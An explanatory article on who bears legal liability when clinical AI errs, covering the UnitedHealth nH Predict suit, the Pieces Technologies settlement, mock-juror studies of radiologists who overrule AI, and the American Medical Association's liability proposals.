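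### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The suit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, software that compares a patient with about six million others in a database and projects how many days of care the patient will need. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

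Potter, a critic of the industry, also explains where the widely quoted "90% error rate" comes from. The complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often the other 99,800 denials were wrong.

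Potter reports that internal documents from naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the software, set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the software projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If reviewers worked under such a target, they might have had time to examine each case but little freedom to disagree with the software.

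UnitedHealth replies that the claim rests on a "faulty premise", saying it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves that dispute for later. The court had earlier dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrode them, but it let claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith proceed. Those two claims depend on UnitedHealth's statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

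UnitedHealth wanted the first stage of evidence-gathering to cover only whether the software had replaced medical directors in the named plaintiffs' own cases, but the court refused. Evidence from other cases could help prove that review was nominal, because a pattern of quick denials across thousands of cases is harder to explain away than a single one.

In the March 2026 order, the court told UnitedHealth to produce documents on staff training, projected savings, and whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also hand over documents from its internal AI Review Board and the performance evaluations, pay records and disciplinary records of the people who make care recommendations. It does not have to disclose the software's source code or the data behind it. In May, the court reset the deadlines for evidence and class certification (U.S. District Court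 for the District of Minnesota, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar class action, according to Potter.

These rulings would not easily apply to a doctor who signs an AI-drafted note without reading it. The insurance plaintiffs can argue that the insurer broke its promise simply because the decision wasn't made by the person it had promised would make it. An injured patient who sues for malpractice normally also has to show that a real review would have prevented the injury.

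### The Pieces settlement

The Texas case concerns what Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, told hospitals about the accuracy of its software. The software drafts summaries of patients' conditions and treatment. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used it and that it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries.

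Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas Attorney General alleged that this rate and the company's other accuracy measures were likely inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. In the September 2024 settlement, Pieces agreed to disclose clearly in its advertising how it defines such measures, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*.

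The settlement does not establish that the hallucination rate Pieces stated was false. Troutman (2024) notes that Pieces denies in the settlement that it broke the law. The company told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated the rate accurately. The agreement lasts five years, but the Attorney General's office can end it after one year if Pieces asks.

An accuracy claim can affect how hard clinicians try to check the summaries, though the case did not test whether they could. If the advertised rate applied to each summary, a doctor who read 20 a day would expect to wait at least 5,000 working days, or more than 20 years, for one severe hallucination, and few people would stay alert for that long. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the same doctor would encounter one about every ten weeks.

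The definition matters for the same reason. A rate per sentence looks much lower than a rate per summary, and a rate measured after clinicians have corrected the drafts is a poor guide to what they need to catch. Hallucination rates also leave out omissions.

### Which records could show whether a review was real?

Access logs can show whether a clinician opened the chart, image or transcript before signing. Opening a file doesn't prove that anyone read it, and a doctor who remembers a consultation well may not have needed to open the transcript. If an AI scribe's maker kept no transcript, there would be no transcript access to log, and its absence would help a patient who claims that the design made checking impossible.

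The hospital also needs to know what was on the screen. Lowe depended on what two screens displayed one afternoon in 2016, and an AI tool's screens and model may change several times a year. The hospital or maker should therefore keep the version in use, the original AI output and the clinician's edits. The signed note alone doesn't show whether the AI wrote the wrong dose or the doctor typed it in.

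Time per case is strongest as evidence of nominal review when it is impossibly short, as alleged in the Cigna suit. Records should show whether the clinician approved outputs one at a time or in a batch, because the average time per case may not reveal the difference.

Override rates can reveal a reviewer who approves everything, if someone has measured the tool's errors separately. Suppose an audit finds that a tool is wrong in 5% of cases, and a reviewer has approved 1,000 cases without changing any. Even a reviewer who caught only one error in ten would override about five on average, and would have less than a 1% chance of overriding none. A high override rate is weaker evidence of careful review, because the reviewer may be rejecting correct outputs.

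Staffing records help distinguish one person's carelessness from an organisation's decision. If a hospital scheduled each clinician for 40 reviews an hour, even a conscientious one had at most 90 seconds per case on average. Targets, training materials and disciplinary records can show whether staff were free to disagree with the software, which is why the UnitedHealth plaintiffs asked for them.

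These records have to be kept long enough to be useful. Lowe's suit against Cerner reached federal court in 2019, three years after the surgery. If a hospital had deleted its logs after six months, the minimum retention period under the EU's AI Act, a doctor who had checked carefully would have had no log to prove it by then.

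## How do jurors judge clinicians who disagree with AI, and who should bear the liability?

Records can show that a radiologist looked at a scan before rejecting an AI's flag, but a jury would still have to decide whether rejecting it was reasonable. Few lawsuits over clinical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have studied the question with mock jurors, who read about an invented case and judge the clinician.

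### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment in NEJM AI with 1,334 mock jurors recruited from the public (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*). Of these, 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and 682 read about one who missed lung cancer. The jurors decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and the researchers counted "no" as siding with the patient.

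Each case had five versions, and the researchers assigned participants to them at random. The percentages who sided with the patient come from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What jurors read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
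| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Compared with the version without AI, the share of jurors who sided with the patient rose by about 17 percentage points in the bleed case and 14 in the cancer case when the AI flagged the abnormality that the radiologist missed. When the AI missed it too, the change was not statistically significant.

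Telling jurors the error rates helped the radiologist a lot in the bleed case. In the cancer case, the drops were only about six and seven points, and with roughly 136 people per version, either could be due to chance.

Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic, and feel more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. This explanation fits the 50% figure well but the 1% figure less well, because a 1% rate makes the AI look reliable. In that case, jurors may have reasoned that if such a reliable tool also missed the bleed, it must have been hard to see.

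A tool can be useful even if half its flags are wrong. Suppose it reads 1,000 head scans, 20 of which show a bleed, and flags 18 of those 20 and 18 scans without a bleed. It catches 90% of the bleeds and wrongly flags fewer than 2% of the other scans, but a radiologist who always agreed with it would report 18 bleeds that don't exist. Jurors who don't know that radiologists routinely have to reject such a tool's flags may mistake a disagreement for recklessness.

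### Reading the scan once or twice

The same research group then tested whether the order in which a radiologist works affects blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the study, which appeared in Nature Health in March 2026 and had 282 participants. In the vignette, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flags the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. The patient receives t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that makes bleeding worse, and suffers irreversible brain damage.

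In the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, half the participants read that a radiologist had interpreted a scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. The others read that the radiologist had interpreted it once without the AI and again after seeing the flag. Of the participants told about a single interpretation, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) of those told about two. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 11 to 33 percentage points.

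Both radiologists missed the bleed, although the one who read twice had an extra chance to see it, and both patients suffered the same injury. The study therefore measures how jurors assign blame rather than whether reading twice is safer. The trial by Everett and colleagues did not settle whether clinicians catch more errors when they form a judgement before seeing the AI's.

The double reading also changed two things, because the radiologist both looked more often and formed a view before seeing the flag. A third version, in which the radiologist looked twice but only after seeing the flag, could show which change matters to jurors.

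In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein said that reading a scan twice takes radiology practices longer but should reduce liability when the radiologist misses something. A practice could adopt double reading for this legal benefit without knowing whether it helps patients. A hurried radiologist could also record "no bleed" after a three-second glance, just to have a first reading on file. Where the hospital sets the workflow, a radiologist who reads only once may take extra blame for the hospital's decision.

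### Disagreeing about treatment

Jurors also seem to penalise disagreement over treatment. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and analysed answers from 1,356. Participants read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment always harmed the patient. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

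In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 with a new US sample. Grouping the average ratings by the dose the patient received separates the effect of the AI's advice from the effect of the dose.

| Dose the doctor gave | Survey year | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
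|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Standard | 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 2020 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| Nonstandard | 2023 | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's agreement raised the rating by 1.22 points in 2020, whichever dose the doctor gave, and by 0.42 points in 2023. Tacconelli and colleagues reasonably describe the 2023 result as a replication because the pattern is the same, but the effect was about two-thirds smaller. The two samples came from different survey panels, so the difference may not reflect a real change in opinion.

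Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The physicians were more lenient overall. They too judged a doctor who gave the nonstandard dose less reasonable when this went against the AI's advice than when it followed it, but for the standard dose the difference was not statistically significant.

Tobia and colleagues point out that the doctors who accepted the AI's advice followed wrong advice, while those who rejected it rejected correct advice. This means people were more forgiving of a doctor who followed a wrong AI than of one who overruled a right one. Yet the public says it wants doctors to question AI. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 81.1% of 524 respondents were very or extremely concerned that future doctors might rely on AI too much.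 The question mentioned doctors failing to think critically, which may have raised the figure.

### A reason to defer or order more tests

Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology studies, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because disagreeing will count against them if they are wrong. Patients then go through the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests, and everyone pays for the extra care. Ordering tests or treatment mainly to avoid being sued is called defensive medicine. In the earlier head CT example, a radiologist who ordered further imaging after every flag would send 18 people without a bleed for another scan.

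Deferring to the AI can also be dangerous. If it wrongly flags a bleed in a patient whose stroke was caused by a clot and the radiologist accepts the finding, the patient may not get a drug that works only if given quickly.

Doctors who overrule AI may deserve some extra scrutiny. Physicians Practice (2026) reports on an August 2026 JAMA essay arguing that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, people who try to correct its errors are likely to make results worse. A juror who has heard this could reasonably ask for a good reason before excusing an override. But how much scrutiny is fair should depend on how accurate the particular tool is. In the basic versions of Bernstein's experiment, all the jurors knew about the AI's accuracy was that it had been right this time.

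These experiments did not observe clinicians, so the effect on their behaviour is inferred. Participants read short online vignettes about a missed bleed, a missed cancer and a chemotherapy dose. They heard no opposing experts and did not deliberate. They judged only the doctor's conduct, not whether it caused the injury.

Deliberation could shrink the differences or enlarge them. If 12 people drawn at random voted as the Nature Health participants did, a majority would initially side with the patient about 94% of the time after a single reading and 47% of the time after a double reading. If early majorities usually prevail, the radiologist's workflow would matter more to a jury than the 22-point difference suggests. But an expert who explained the tool's false flags might persuade most jurors to side with the radiologist under either workflow.

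Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. But Tobia and colleagues note that lawyers negotiate with the likely verdict in mind, so jurors' attitudes can affect those cases too.

### Does blame fall too heavily on the clinician?

Researchers at Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas at Austin addressed doctors' liability when using AI in JAMA Health Forum in 2025. One of them, Christopher Myers, warns in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) that AI meant to assist doctors may place "an immense, almost superhuman, burden" on them. McCombs School of Business' *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* explains that doctors are increasingly expected to use AI to minimise errors, but laws don't support them in doing so. The researchers predict that liability will depend on whom society considers at fault. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* describes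 doctors as being in a "no-win" position, accountable for decisions made with tools they may not fully understand.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had earlier described a similar problem in aviation and nuclear power. She used the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an accident despite having little control over what went wrong. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

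The mock-juror studies support Elish's argument only in part. In most versions the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong, so the radiologist could not be blamed for an AI error. In the version that tests the argument most closely, both missed the abnormality. Participants blamed the radiologist about as often as when there was no AI, so the AI's error did not excuse the radiologist. But participants could judge only the radiologist. A study that let them divide the blame among the radiologist, the hospital and the AI's maker would be a much better test.

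### What the American Medical Association wants

In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The AMA wants any hospital, insurer or technology vendor that requires the use of a particular product to be held responsible for harmful errors that result.

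The policy followed an AMA issue brief that assigns separate duties to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's view that doctors should not have to shield patients from a tool's errors when other people control much of how it is built and introduced. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) adds that the framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, contract terms under which one party covers another's legal losses. A vendor could use such a clause to pass its liability to the practice that bought the tool.

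Whom the law would protect depends on what "used as intended" means. Suppose an AI scribe's instructions require the doctor to compare every note with the conversation. The law would protect almost nobody if missing an error counted as failing to follow the instructions, but it would protect a doctor who never read the note if signing it were enough. A workable law would have to specify the check required and take into account whether the product and the doctor's schedule allowed it.

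In June, the AMA also adopted policies to keep AI under physicians' oversight. Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports that the AMA wants tools used at the treating physician's direction. A general exemption is harder to defend for the person who directs the tool's use. The AMA can reply that a physician who directs the tool's use still doesn't control whether it keeps a transcript.

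### The case for keeping clinicians liable

The clinician is often the only person who sees both the patient and the AI's output, so may be the only one who can stop a particular error. Liability gives clinicians a reason to check the output. If doctors could sign unread notes without legal risk, some would probably read fewer of them, although professional discipline and concern for patients would still encourage care.

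Many clinicians accept this responsibility. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, most of the German general practice trainees interviewed said physicians remained responsible for decisions. A speaker on a panel covered by Medical Economics agreed that physicians are ultimately responsible for outcomes, but wanted developers to be required to disclose what their tools can do. Radiologists are more divided. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome from AI and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

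### Who could have made the error easier to catch?

One way to compare these proposals is by whether they hold liable whoever could have made the error easier to catch. Suppose an AI scribe records a wrong dose, a doctor signs the note, and the patient is harmed. If the scribe kept no transcript, its maker could have made the error easier to catch. If the dose was linked to a transcript but the hospital left the doctor no time to open it, the hospital could have. If the doctor had the link and the time but signed without looking, the doctor should be liable.

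Making the clinician liable in every case gets only the last of these right. It is also an inefficient way to improve checking. If 1,000 doctors each write 24 notes a day and spend an extra 30 seconds per note searching for the evidence behind the doses, they use 200 hours a day between them. The maker could build a link to that evidence once, but has less reason to do so if the doctors are liable for the errors.

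The AMA's proposal works better when the maker is at fault, if patients can recover the money from the maker. It works less well for hospitals, because their liability would depend on whether they required the tool. A hospital could call an AI scribe optional while scheduling so many patients that nobody could keep up without it. Tying the hospital's liability to the time and authority it gives clinicians would fix this problem.

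Restricting indemnification clauses passes the test easily because it stops a maker from shifting the cost of a poor design to its customers. Compulsory insurance mainly ensures there is money to compensate patients. It would improve checking only if insurers charged more for tools whose errors users seldom catch, and insurers would need detection rates to do that.

The bleed experiment suggests that disclosing performance data could help both clinicians and jurors. But Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, is urging the FDA to avoid post-sale monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. Without monitoring, a radiologist on trial might have no reliable figure for how often the tool's flags are wrong in practice.

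Holding the maker liable for everything would fail the test when a doctor ignores good evidence, and could encourage defensive design. A maker that pays for every missed bleed but not for false alarms has a reason to make its tool flag more scans. Radiologists would then have more flags to reject, and more chances to reject one wrongly and be punished by a jury. The weakness of a fixed equal split between doctor and maker is that neither could reduce its share by making errors easier to catch.

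Dividing liability by fault can be hard on patients, who may face three defendants blaming one another and a model they can't inspect. A law could let the patient recover the full amount from any defendant found at fault, and leave the defendants to settle their shares afterwards. The maker and the hospital are better placed than the patient to argue over those shares, because they hold most of the design records, schedules and logs needed to do so.
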